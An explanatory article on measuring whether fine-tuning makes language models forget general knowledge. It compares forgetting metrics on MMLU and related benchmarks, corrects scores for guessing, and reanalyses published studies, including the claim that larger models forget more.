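# Measuring Whether Fine-Tuning Erodes a Language Model's General Knowledge

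## Fine-tuning, general knowledge and the claim that one erodes the other

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large collection of numbers adjusted during training. Companies and research groups often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further to suit a particular field or task, such as medicine or one manufacturer's technical manuals. The model's score on tests of general knowledge is often lower afterward, and most readers take the drop to mean that the model has lost some of what it knew.

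A language model's knowledge of chromosomes, for example, is spread across weights that it also uses for grammar and arithmetic, so fine-tuning that changes those weights for a new task can disrupt knowledge the model already had. The open questions are how much knowledge is lost and whether a lower test score is good evidence of any loss.

### How developers train and adapt a model

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in huge amounts of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Facts get into the weights along the way, since a model predicts better if it gives "Paris" a high probability after "the capital of France is". *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for one family of models from the Allen Institute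 for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and was followed by much shorter stages on selected material and long documents. For the version with 32 billion weights, pretraining and these shorter stages took about 47 days, and the later stages that turned it into a reasoning assistant took about nine.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Any further training counts as adaptation. The starting model is the model before the adaptation under study, whether it is a base model or already follows instructions, and the adapted model is the same model afterwards.

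In continued pretraining, developers train a model further on next-token prediction, using a large body of raw text from one domain, such as law or program code. The training loss is the same as in the original pretraining, the sum over all tokens of −log p(token | preceding text). Chen et al. (2025), in *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, define the procedure as one that "specializes the model while retaining its general abilities", which assumes an answer to the question at issue. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes a common precaution against losing general abilities, which is to mix older or more general text into the new material. The developers of one Japanese model did this when they continued training Llama 2 on Japanese and English together.

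Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on examples instead of raw text. Each example is a prompt and an answer written by a person or another model, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. Developers use SFT both to turn a base model into an assistant and to teach an existing assistant one narrow job. The number of examples differs greatly between the two uses. The Olmo 3 recipe, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses, has 2.1 million examples ranging from chat to mathematics. A firm that adapts a model to its own manuals may have ten or twenty thousand, all on one subject.

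Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, DPO, which compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy of itself. The loss for one pair is −log σ(β(log a − log b)). The factor by which the preferred answer has become more probable than under the reference copy is a, and b is the same factor for the rejected answer. β is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start of training, a and b are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other lowers the loss to 0.22. The reference copy discourages drift, but only on the kinds of prompt in the training set.

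In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, or from a program that checks something such as whether a mathematical result is right. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the model departs from its earlier behaviour.

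Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts which numbers training can change, and developers can combine it with any of these kinds of training. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, one such original matrix can have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they have about 98,000 numbers. Subtracting BA restores the starting model. After full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, developers can restore the starting model only if they kept a copy.

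Sequential adaptation means training one model in several rounds, with the data from earlier rounds unavailable or only partly available. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the aim at step k as fitting task k while keeping the total loss over tasks 1 to k low, despite this limit on earlier data. The paper points out that an ordinary assistant is already a case of sequential adaptation. It goes through SFT, then one or more rounds of preference or reward training, then revisions after release, and each round may damage what earlier ones established.

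### Where "catastrophic forgetting" comes from

The phrase "catastrophic forgetting" goes back to experiments that McCloskey and Cohen published in 1989, on neural networks vastly smaller than any language model. In the best known, recounted in French's *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), a network first learned to answer all 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one. McCloskey and Cohen then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds of the new training, the share of old sums it got right had dropped from 100% to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth it was zero. People who learn new material also lose some of the old, but gradually, and "catastrophic" marked that contrast. French attributes the forgetting to old and new learning sharing a single set of weights. He also reports that in domains with a lot of internal regularity,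 a network first trained on a random sample of the domain no longer suffered the collapse, a finding that bears on language models. Writers on language models now apply the phrase to falls of one or two percentage points.

### MMLU and its relatives

General knowledge is usually measured with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled it from freely available practice exams and similar sources, with the stated aim of measuring what models learn in pretraining. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. They counted 14,079 test questions, while more recent evaluations, such as the one in *Industrial-Instruction* (Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues, 2026), use 14,042. Every question has four options, so the chance level is 25%.

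One question from the professional medicine section is roughly as follows. A surgeon removes a man's cancerous thyroid and ties off several vessels on the left side of the neck to stop bleeding. Blood tests afterwards show low calcium. Which damaged vessel explains this: (A) a branch of the costocervical trunk, (B) a branch of the external carotid artery, (C) a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, or (D) a tributary of the internal jugular vein? The answer is C.

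*MMLU-Pro* (2024) is a harder successor to MMLU. It has more questions that require reasoning, and it offers ten answer options, which lowers the chance level to 10%. Reasoning step by step before answering improves scores on MMLU-Pro but did not on the original MMLU. The full MMLU-Pro test set has 12,032 questions in 14 categories, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026).

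Closed-book question answering gives the model a question with no answer options and no passage to consult, so the model must answer from its weights and lucky guesses are rare. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced the name. In the open-book version, the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. *NanoKnow* (2026) ran both tests on small models of several sizes and found that accuracy was much higher with the passage at every size. A model that fails closed-book but succeeds open-book can evidently read the question and phrase a reply, so the failure lies in recall.

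### Knowing, reasoning and following instructions

General knowledge here means facts about the world that a model can state without finding them in the prompt. To answer the thyroid question, a model must know that small glands beside the thyroid regulate calcium and that their blood comes from an artery that branches from the thyrocervical trunk. It must also reason from the low calcium to the glands, and from the glands to the vessel that supplies them. Finally, it must follow the prompt's instructions and name one option in a form that the scoring program recognises. A model can be marked wrong for failing at any of these steps, and the mark does not show which one it failed.

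Other MMLU questions mainly test either reasoning or recall. Hendrycks and colleagues give one that asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The answer is 76, and finding it requires no facts about the world. Another asks how many chromosomes a human somatic cell contains. GPT-3 chose 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence, but the answer is 46. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that GPT-3 stated the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but then completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) divides the questions of MMLU-Pro into a reasoning subset and a memory subset.

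One model can beat another on one of these abilities and trail it on a second. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 86.4% on MMLU, against 77.1% for an instruction-tuned model of the same size from the previous generation, but 30.9% against 37.2% on PopQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options. Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, beats the Olmo 3.1 model by 2.4 points on MMLU and trails it by more than 30 on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following. These models differ in far more than one round of adaptation, so the figures don't measure the effect of adaptation, but they make it hard to treat any one of these scores as a stand-in for the others. Adaptation can also weaken one ability in particular. *IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) starts from the observation that naive continued pretraining makes a model that already follows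 instructions follow them less well.

### From a lower score to lost knowledge

Researchers usually infer forgetting from a drop in benchmark scores, as Bakhtiari and colleagues recently did. They fine-tuned a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on questions and answers about Panasonic's technical documents, and ran MMLU before and after. The starting model scored 72.13%. One adapted model scored 70.87%, which they describe as a small but measurable forgetting effect. Another scored 72.08%, which they took to mean that it had kept almost all its general knowledge. The general claim that fine-tuning erodes a model's knowledge and abilities follows from such figures only if one accepts five premises.

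1. *The score fell by more than chance and noise explain.* On 14,042 questions, a fall of 1.26 points comes to about 177 questions and a fall of 0.05 points to about seven. Some correct answers on a four-option test are lucky guesses, and a second run of the same model can give a different score if it picks its words at random. Ettinger and colleagues found differences between small models hard enough to tell from benchmark noise that they pooled related tests and dropped some noisy ones.

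2. *Both scores came from tests that made the same demands of both models.* Identical questions do not guarantee this. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, had to show base models a few worked examples just to teach them the answer format. They also describe how a model specialised for programming may answer a question about the US president and then carry on into code, which makes it hard to pick out the answer.

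3. *A wrong answer means that the knowledge is gone.* Harmon and colleagues themselves caution that their measure of forgetting may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge that the model still has. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) had earlier located the difficulty of closed-book answering in two places, remembering the fact and answering with it once remembered. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives a sharp instance, several base models whose internal states separated true from false statements almost perfectly while their answers did not.

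4. *The loss comes from adapting at all, and not from how the developers ran the training.* The two Panasonic models already put this in doubt. They had the same starting model and the same training settings, and differed in which AI system had written the training questions.

5. *The benchmark stands for general capability.* *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing the safety of fine-tuned models, describes MMLU as a strong indicator of general knowledge and reasoning. Four-option exam questions leave out conversation, long documents and most practical work, and the PopQA figures suggest that they are an imperfect guide even to factual recall.

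A study can support some of these claims and not others. For instance, it may show convincingly that one model lost some facts, but give no reason to think a different fine-tuning recipe would have caused as much loss.

People who adapt models should respond differently to a lower benchmark score depending on its cause. If the drop is noise, they should do nothing, and if it comes from the prompt, they should fix the test. If the model still holds the knowledge but no longer produces it, a little more training may bring it back. Erasure is better prevented, by mixing general text into the training data, making smaller updates, or using a method such as LoRA that trains fewer parameters. But prevention can also limit what the model learns. When Bakhtiari and colleagues tried LoRA on the Panasonic questions, accuracy stayed at about 28.5%, whereas full fine-tuning raised it to about 42%. A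 developer who used LoRA to protect 1.26 points of MMLU would have given up nearly all of that gain.

For people deciding whether an adapted model is still fit for use, such as a hospital buying one or an auditor reviewing it, a drop in accuracy under realistic prompts counts against the model even if the weights still hold all the facts, because a fact the model never produces is no use to its users. An unchanged average score can also hide losses, since new correct answers can offset lost ones. Harmon and colleagues argue that a model that has forgotten one US president does not make up for it by learning another, because a person who asks about the forgotten one still gets a wrong answer.

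## Forgetting as a drop in benchmark accuracy

Studies of forgetting usually report one number computed from average scores, but not all of them use the same formula. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on three tasks in a row and tests it after each round. The hypothetical scores below are percentages. MMLU and the coding test measure abilities the model had at the start, and the last three rows give its accuracy on each new task once it has trained on that task.

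| Test | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60 | 57 | 54 | 54 |
| Coding | 40 | 36 | 32 | 30 |
| Task 1 | | 80 | 74 | 71 |
| Task 2 | | | 70 | 66 |
| Task 3 | | | | 75 |

The plain accuracy drop is A₀ − A_T, the starting model's score minus its score after the last round. For MMLU it is 60 − 54 = 6 points. The drop depends only on these two scores, so it would still be 6 points if the score had fallen to 30 in round 2 and then recovered to 54.

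*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures forgetting as an average relative decrease, called FG. For each benchmark and each round m, the relative decrease is (R₀ − R_m)/R₀, where R₀ is the starting score and R_m is the score after that round. FG is the average of these decreases over rounds and benchmarks. The relative decreases for MMLU are 5%, 10% and 10%, with a mean of 8.3%. For coding they are 10%, 20% and 25%, with a mean of 18.3%, so FG for the two tests together is 13.3%. Averaging over rounds makes a late collapse look smaller. A model that stayed at 60 for two rounds and fell to 30 in the third would have an FG of 16.7%, although it had lost half its score.

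Recent studies often report the mean drop over a retention suite, a set of unrelated benchmarks run before and after training. In the example, the two old abilities average 50 at the start and 42 at the end, a mean drop of 8 points. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used six benchmarks. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, expanded these to nine categories and subtracted the starting model's average accuracy over all nine from the adapted model's. Each category has the same weight, so a nine-point fall on MMLU alone lowers the mean by one point. A large mean drop can also occur with little change in the general-knowledge score. Joshi and colleagues traced most of the mean drop in their experiments to tests on which the model writes out a reply, such as coding and mathematics, while MMLU stayed fairly stable.

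Backward transfer measures how accuracy on each new task, rather than on MMLU, changes after the model has learned that task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) defined it in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* for a model that learns T tasks in order. If R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, backward transfer is the average of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over tasks 1 to T − 1. A negative value means forgetting, and the example gives ((71 − 80) + (66 − 70))/2 = −6.5 points. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato studied small image classifiers that started from random weights, so there was no earlier knowledge to lose. To include general knowledge, a researcher can treat pretraining as an extra first task with MMLU as its test, which gives (−6 − 9 − 4)/3 = −6.3 points. Researchers who count question by question use the same term more narrowly, for questions that go from wrong to right.

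Absolute and relative drops can rank two models in opposite orders. A model that falls from 80 to 73 loses 7 points, or 8.75% of its score, while one that falls from 40 to 34 loses only 6 points but 15% of its score. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) reports relative changes because it combines many tests with different scales, and sorts them into bands: none (up to 1%), minor (up to 5%), moderate (up to 10%), major (up to 20%) and catastrophic. By these bands, the first model's loss is moderate and the second's is major.

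### Five tasks in a row

Luo and colleagues ran one of the early studies of whether a generative model keeps its general knowledge while it trains on one task after another. They tested nine models. One was the 7.1-billion-weight version of BLOOM, a multilingual model. Four were versions, with 1.1 to 7.1 billion weights, of BLOOMZ, which is BLOOM after further training to follow instructions. Two were sizes of mT0, which had similar instruction training but uses one network to read the prompt and another to write the reply. The last two were LLaMA-7b, a base model from Meta, and Alpaca-7b, which is LLaMA-7b after training on 52,000 instruction examples.

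Every model trained on the same five writing tasks in the same order: rewriting text in simpler words, replying with empathy in a conversation, writing the question that a long answer addresses, explaining why two sentences were unrelated, and writing a headline that met a constraint, such as containing a given word. The training used 100,000 examples, three passes through the data and a learning rate (the number that scales each update to the weights) of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Training on each task used only that task's data. After each task, Luo and colleagues ran MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, along with tests of reasoning and reading comprehension.

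The models learned the new tasks. For example, BLOOMZ-7.1b's explanations improved from 51.47 to 68.71 on a measure of similarity to the reference answers. But the models' MMLU scores fell as follows.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Drop in points | FG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-1.1b | 27.19 | 23.84 | 3.35 | 9.54% |
| BLOOMZ-1.7b | 28.72 | 24.52 | 4.20 | 10.72% |
| BLOOMZ-3b | 30.04 | 24.29 | 5.75 | 14.63% |
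| BLOOMZ-7.1b | 33.08 | 25.61 | 7.47 | 18.37% |
| BLOOM-7.1b | 29.42 | 24.83 | 4.59 | 13.54% |
| mT0-1.2b | 26.82 | 22.47 | 4.35 | 9.18% |
| mT0-3.7b | 30.99 | 20.14 | 10.85 | 20.15% |
| LLaMA-7b | 37.27 | 24.05 | 13.22 | 34.57% |
| Alpaca-7b | 39.29 | 29.88 | 9.41 | 18.14% |

The choice of measure matters here, because Alpaca-7b lost about two points more than BLOOMZ-7.1b but has a slightly lower FG. LLaMA-7b's FG is almost as large as its final relative loss of 35.5%, so nearly all of the drop came with the first task, text simplification. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar drop for Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA. A 7-billion-weight version scored 40.53 after general instruction training and 23.31 after further training on text simplification.

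Luo and colleagues found that forgetting was general, with reading comprehension falling more steeply than MMLU (from 48.79 to 33.05 for BLOOMZ-7.1b). General instruction data seemed to reduce it. LLaMA-7b's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.72 to 30 when they mixed 10,000 general examples into the five tasks, and to 26.8 when they didn't. They were most surprised that forgetting became more severe as models grew, and this is the conclusion others have repeated. Harmon and colleagues, citing the 2025 journal version, summarise the study as finding a drop of about 10% on MMLU and forgetting that worsens with scale.

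### Chance level and the share known

Each of these scores includes lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues separate the two with a simple model, in which a language model either knows the answer to a question or guesses uniformly among the k options. If it knows a share s of the answers, its accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives

s = (k·a − 1)/(k − 1),

which for MMLU's four options is (4a − 1)/3. An accuracy of 25% converts to 0, and an accuracy of 70% converts to 60%, because a model that knows 60% of the answers guesses the other 40% and gets a quarter of those right.

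The conversion makes every drop a third larger, as long as both scores stay above chance. When a model stops knowing an answer, it still has one chance in four of being marked right, so accuracy falls by only three quarters of a point for each point of knowledge lost. The Panasonic model's loss of 1.26 points of accuracy is therefore a loss of 1.68 points of share known. The conversion can't change which of two models lost more points, but it can change which lost the larger fraction, because 25% accuracy becomes the new zero.

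The formula assumes that a model guesses at random among all the options when it doesn't know the answer. A model that can rule out two options on every question but never decide between the other two scores 50%, which converts to 33.3%, though it knows none of the answers outright. Confident mistakes make the estimate too low. A model that knows 60% of the answers, guesses on 20% and firmly believes something false on the remaining 20% scores 65%, which converts to 53.3%. If fine-tuning changes how a model behaves when it is unsure, its converted scores before and after training are not strictly comparable.

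### Do larger models forget more?

BLOOMZ-1.1b started at 27.19, only 2.19 points above chance, which converts to knowing 2.9% of the answers. If it had fallen back to pure guessing, its score would have dropped by 8%. The same fall to chance would have lowered the score of BLOOMZ-7.1b, which started at 33.08, by 24%. FG divides the drop by the whole starting score, including the points from guessing, so a model that falls to chance has a higher FG if it started higher, and larger models start higher. Luo and colleagues remark that models of every size ended near random guessing and that the higher starting scores may explain the trend.

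Reading comprehension is a better test because all four sizes of BLOOMZ started well above chance on it. The benchmark, RACE, also has four options per question, so the same formula applies, but s is now the share of questions that the model answers without guessing.

| Model | MMLU share known, before | After | Reading share, before | After | Reading share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-1.1b | 2.9% | 0% | 15.7% | 3.0% | 81% |
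| BLOOMZ-1.7b | 5.0% | 0% | 23.5% | 6.8% | 71% |
| BLOOMZ-3b | 6.7% | 0% | 31.1% | 8.5% | 73% |
| BLOOMZ-7.1b | 10.8% | 0.8% | 31.7% | 10.7% | 66% |

FG for reading comprehension rises from 18% for the smallest model to about 27% for the two largest. After correcting for guessing, however, the smallest model lost the largest fraction of its ability and the largest model lost the smallest. On MMLU, the three smaller models lost all the ability the formula can detect, and the largest lost 92%. Luo and colleagues' data are therefore poor evidence that forgetting gets worse with model size. The data fit a simpler explanation, that training brought every model most of the way down to chance accuracy and the larger models started further above it.

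The same floor affects a later result that seemed to confirm theirs. Li and colleagues trained three models on general instructions and then on a second instruction dataset, with identical settings. On MMLU, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, went from 23.16 to 23.04, Llama2-7B from 40.53 to 31.13 and Llama2-13B from 48.15 to 28.23. The researchers concluded that larger models forget more. But TinyLlama started below chance, so its flat score doesn't show that it resisted forgetting. After the conversion to share known, the 13B model still lost more than the 7B model. The 7B model's share fell from 20.7% to 8.2%, a loss of 61%, and the 13B model's from 30.9% to 4.3%, a loss of 86%.

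The strongest evidence that larger models lose more comes from Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used LoRA to fine-tune instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on the same five kinds of task, with 1,000 training examples for each, and averaged the results over seven runs. The mean score across six benchmarks fell by 9.3 points for the model with 1.5 billion weights, 14.4 for 3 billion, 17.1 for 7 billion and 20.9 for 14 billion. The relative drop also rose, from 19.2% to 30.6%. After fine-tuning, the largest model scored lower than the smallest had before fine-tuning.

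Correcting for guessing reduces this trend but doesn't remove it. Of the six benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag have four options and WinoGrande has two, so guessing on these three alone contributes 16.7 points to the average. Subtracting those points from the starting scores gives relative drops of about 30%, 35%, 35% and 40%. But Riemer and colleagues chose the learning rate after trial runs on the 3-billion-weight model and used it for all four sizes, so it may have been too high for the largest. When they added a mild penalty for departing from the starting model's predictions, the drops were 1.8, 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0 points, with no clear relation to size. Joshi and colleagues repeated their 7-billion-weight analysis on a model with 14 billion weights and again found that some training settings caused severe forgetting, while others gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting.

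Other studies found the opposite effect or none at all. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) 

reviews several of them. The same paper reports that Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that pretrained models forget less as they grow, possibly because larger models keep their internal representations more separate. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on some language pairs and tested on others, and found much less forgetting in Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights than with 0.5 billion. Harmon and colleagues found slightly less forgetting in larger models after continued pretraining. Shenfeld and colleagues found the trade-off between learning and forgetting unchanged from 3 to 14 billion weights, and Thede and colleagues found no consistent dependence on size across seven models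 with 4 to 80 billion. Even Luo and colleagues' own result has become muddled along the way, since *RL's Razor* cites their paper among those showing that scale makes models more robust.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each experiment holds fixed. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, argue that forgetting depends on spare capacity. They pretrained a very small model, with 6 million weights, on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per weight. It could not get better at Spanish without getting worse at English, even when they penalised changes in its predictions on old text, whereas a model with about 20 pretraining tokens per weight could. Among models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, though mixing in text resembling the original training data reduced forgetting much more than size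 did. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that forgetting in the Pythia models fell from 3.1 nats (the unit of the training loss) at 160 million weights to about 0.1 at 12 billion. The paper attributes this to the amount of new data instead, because the larger models saw few new tokens per weight, and describes their forgetting as "deferred rather than absent" because it appears with longer training. Size alone is therefore a weak guide to how much a model will forget during a given adaptation.

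### Is the knowledge gone?

*Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses MMLU to measure whether a model has kept its general-purpose knowledge. If MMLU is read this way, Luo and colleagues' converted results show large losses. LLaMA-7b's share of known answers fell from 16.4% to zero. Of the nine models, only Alpaca-7b finished clearly above chance, and its share fell from 19.0% to 6.5%.

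But several models scored too low for forgetting alone to explain. A model that had lost all its knowledge would guess, and guessing on 14,042 questions gives a score between about 24.3% and 25.7% 95% of the time. mT0-3.7b scored 20.14%, almost five points below chance, which converts to a share known of −6.5%. A model with no information about the answers couldn't avoid the right ones so consistently.

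A model could score below 25% on a four-option test for a few reasons. Some replies may not match any option. If a fifth of them are unusable and the rest are random, the expected score is 20%. The model may also choose the same letter almost every time, in which case its score is that letter's share of the answer key, which need not be exactly 25%. Or it may favor certain wrong options, as GPT-3 favored 23 on the chromosome question, in which case it is still responding to the content of the question. The average score is consistent with all of these, so telling them apart requires the individual answers.

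Harmon and colleagues set negative shares to zero, which is reasonable for a quantity that cannot be negative, but it hides a sign that the model is doing something other than guessing. Without the conversion, differences between scores below the floor can be mistaken for differences in knowledge. Luo and colleagues compared mT0-3.7b with BLOOMZ-3b, which started within a point of each other on MMLU, and concluded that BLOOMZ's single-network design retains more. BLOOMZ ended at 24.29 and mT0 at 20.14, both below the 25% floor. Both models' measured knowledge on MMLU is therefore zero, and the gap between their scores reflects something else about how they answer.

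The reading comprehension scores give another reason to doubt that a drop in benchmark accuracy measures lost knowledge. A RACE question comes with the passage that contains the answer, so a model needs few stored facts to get it right. LLaMA-7b's score on these questions nevertheless fell from 41.36 to 27.62, close to guessing. Training on the five tasks damaged its ability to read a passage and pick an option, and the same damage would lower its MMLU score even if it had kept every fact. Alpaca-7b's results support this interpretation. It had the same pretraining as LLaMA-7b but had also been trained to follow varied instructions. It started only two points higher on MMLU and finished almost six points higher after the same five tasks. Instruction training adds few facts to a model, so it probably protected the ability to answer test questions more than the knowledge itself.

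Li and colleagues' largest model, Llama2-13B, lost 86% of its share known on MMLU, while its average on a group of reasoning tests barely moved, from 64.37 to 64.12. The model could evidently still handle a test, which makes real loss of knowledge more plausible than it is for LLaMA-7b. But its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that also require stored facts, fell only from 63.73 to 54.58. Either the training removed mainly the more specialised knowledge that MMLU tests, or something about the MMLU prompt no longer suited the model, and average scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

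## Forgetting counted question by question

A model's average score can stay the same after fine-tuning even if it now misses many questions it used to answer correctly. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 questions right before fine-tuning. If it gets ten of those wrong afterward and ten of the others right, its accuracy is still 70%.

Harmon and colleagues argue that these ten losses are forgetting, whatever the model gained elsewhere. Averaging treats the questions in a benchmark as interchangeable, and for some tasks they nearly are. A model that recognises cats in photographs is no less skilled if it misses a different cat than before. Facts aren't interchangeable in this way. In their example, a model that forgets one US president can't make up for it by learning another. Lawyers and doctors may also rely on a model for particular kinds of question, and an unchanged average wouldn't show that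 it had got worse at those.

How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. The developer of a general chatbot, whose users ask about everything, can reasonably treat ten gains as offsetting ten losses, but a hospital that approved the starting model after testing it on 200 of its own questions can't. The argument also assumes that each changed answer reflects a change in what the model knows, and much of the difficulty is in testing that assumption.

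### Four outcomes for each question

Harmon and colleagues give the same N questions to the starting model and the adapted model, and sort each question by its two results.

| Before | After | Name |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | retention |
| right | wrong | forgetting |
| wrong | right | backward transfer |
| wrong | wrong | non-acquisition |

Item-level forgetting, F, is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong after adaptation, and backward transfer, BT, is the share that go from wrong to right. Questions answered correctly both times add equally to accuracy before and after, so the accuracy drop equals F − BT. A drop of one point could therefore come from losing 1% of questions and gaining none, or from losing 20% and gaining 19%. Distinguishing these cases requires the individual answers, which few studies publish, though Harmon and colleagues released theirs.

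### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some of these changes are due to chance. If two models guess at random on two-option questions, a quarter of the answers will go from right to wrong on average, because the first model gets half of the questions right and the second gets half of those wrong.

To remove the luck, Harmon and colleagues use their know-or-guess model, in which accuracy a implies a share known of s = (k·a − 1)/(k − 1). The remaining correct answers, a − s, are lucky guesses, and their share comes to

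x = (1 − a)/(k − 1).

At 80% accuracy with four options, the model knows 73.3% of the answers and guessed another 6.7% correctly.

A question goes from right to wrong by luck if the starting model guessed it correctly and the adapted model gets it wrong. Harmon and colleagues multiply the two shares:

F_chance = (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_post).

For backward transfer, they multiply the share wrong before by the share of lucky guesses after:

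BT_chance = (1 − a_pre) × (1 − a_post)/(k − 1).

They subtract F_chance from F and BT_chance from BT, and set any negative result to zero. F_chance and BT_chance are equal, so the correction does not change the net drop unless a negative result is set to zero.

The ceiling on forgetting is s before adaptation, and the ceiling on gains is s afterwards. These ceilings show when a loss is small only because the model had little to lose. On a group of difficult mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights lost 1.6% out of a possible 3.7% during instruction tuning, which is over two fifths of what it could do.

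### A small net drop in a coding model

Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by continuing to pretrain Qwen2.5 on a large amount of code. Harmon and colleagues compare the 7-billion-parameter versions of the two models. The coding model seems to have forgotten little when measured by the fall in average accuracy, the conventional measure, but counting question by question shows considerably more forgetting. The table gives their corrected figures for five of their nine test categories, using the ceilings as the share known.

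| Category | Known before | Known after | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal arts | 74.2% | 67.6% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Science and technology | 56.5% | 52.0% | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| Culture | 64.8% | 60.8% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| Logic | 52.5% | 51.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% |
| Common sense | 60.8% | 67.2% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| All nine categories | 60.4% | 57.6% | 7.6% | 6.2% |

In logic, the share of questions known barely changed, but nearly one question in ten went from known to unknown, and nearly one in ten went the other way. In common sense, the average rose, so the conventional measure shows no forgetting, while counting question by question shows 9%. Harmon and colleagues call this level of forgetting moderate, but they define moderate as 10% to 20%, and only culture, of the nine categories, reaches that range.

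The first two rows matter most for general knowledge because they consist almost entirely of MMLU subjects such as law, history, medicine and physics. In those rows the model lost two to three times as many correct answers as it gained, so the average showed most of the damage. The average hid the most damage in the logic, common sense and culture category, which consists of questions about sport and film recommendations.

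### Testing the correction on numbers

Harmon and colleagues illustrate the correction with a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions. They put raw forgetting at 10% and corrected forgetting at about 6%. But their formula gives a correction of 0.20/3 × 0.30 = 0.02, or 2 points, which leaves 8%. Raw forgetting is also 10% only if no answer went from wrong to right; otherwise it would be higher. The example appears in both the October 2025 preprint and the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

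A bigger problem is that the formula gives nonzero forgetting and backward transfer even for a model whose knowledge has not changed. Suppose a model scores 80% on both tests, knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses afresh on the other 26.7% each time. A guess is right the first time and wrong the second with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, so 5.0% of all answers go from right to wrong, and another 5.0% go from wrong to right. The formula subtracts only 0.20/3 × 0.20, or 1.3%, from each, which leaves 3.7% forgetting and 3.7% backward transfer.

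The formula is wrong because it multiplies the share of lucky answers, 6.7%, by the error rate on the whole second test, 20%. That would be correct if a question the model guessed correctly the first time were no more likely than any other to be wrong the second time. But the model is still guessing on these questions, so it gets 75% of them wrong. Multiplying 6.7% by 75% gives the full 5.0%.

Harmon and colleagues say they assume that the guesses before and after training are independent. The fresh guesses in this example are independent in the usual sense, since the second choice does not depend on the first. But the formula requires a stronger assumption, that the questions a model doesn't know before training are unrelated to the ones it doesn't know afterwards. That would be true of a model that had swapped its facts for a random new set of the same size, which is about as far from an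 unchanged model as possible.

For any unchanged model that guesses again on each test, the share of answers that go from right to wrong is (1 − a)/k, and the formula subtracts (1 − a)²/(k − 1). The values for four options are below.

| Accuracy on both tests | Right to wrong | Subtracted | Reported as forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0% |
| 40% | 15.0% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| 62.5% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
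| 80% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
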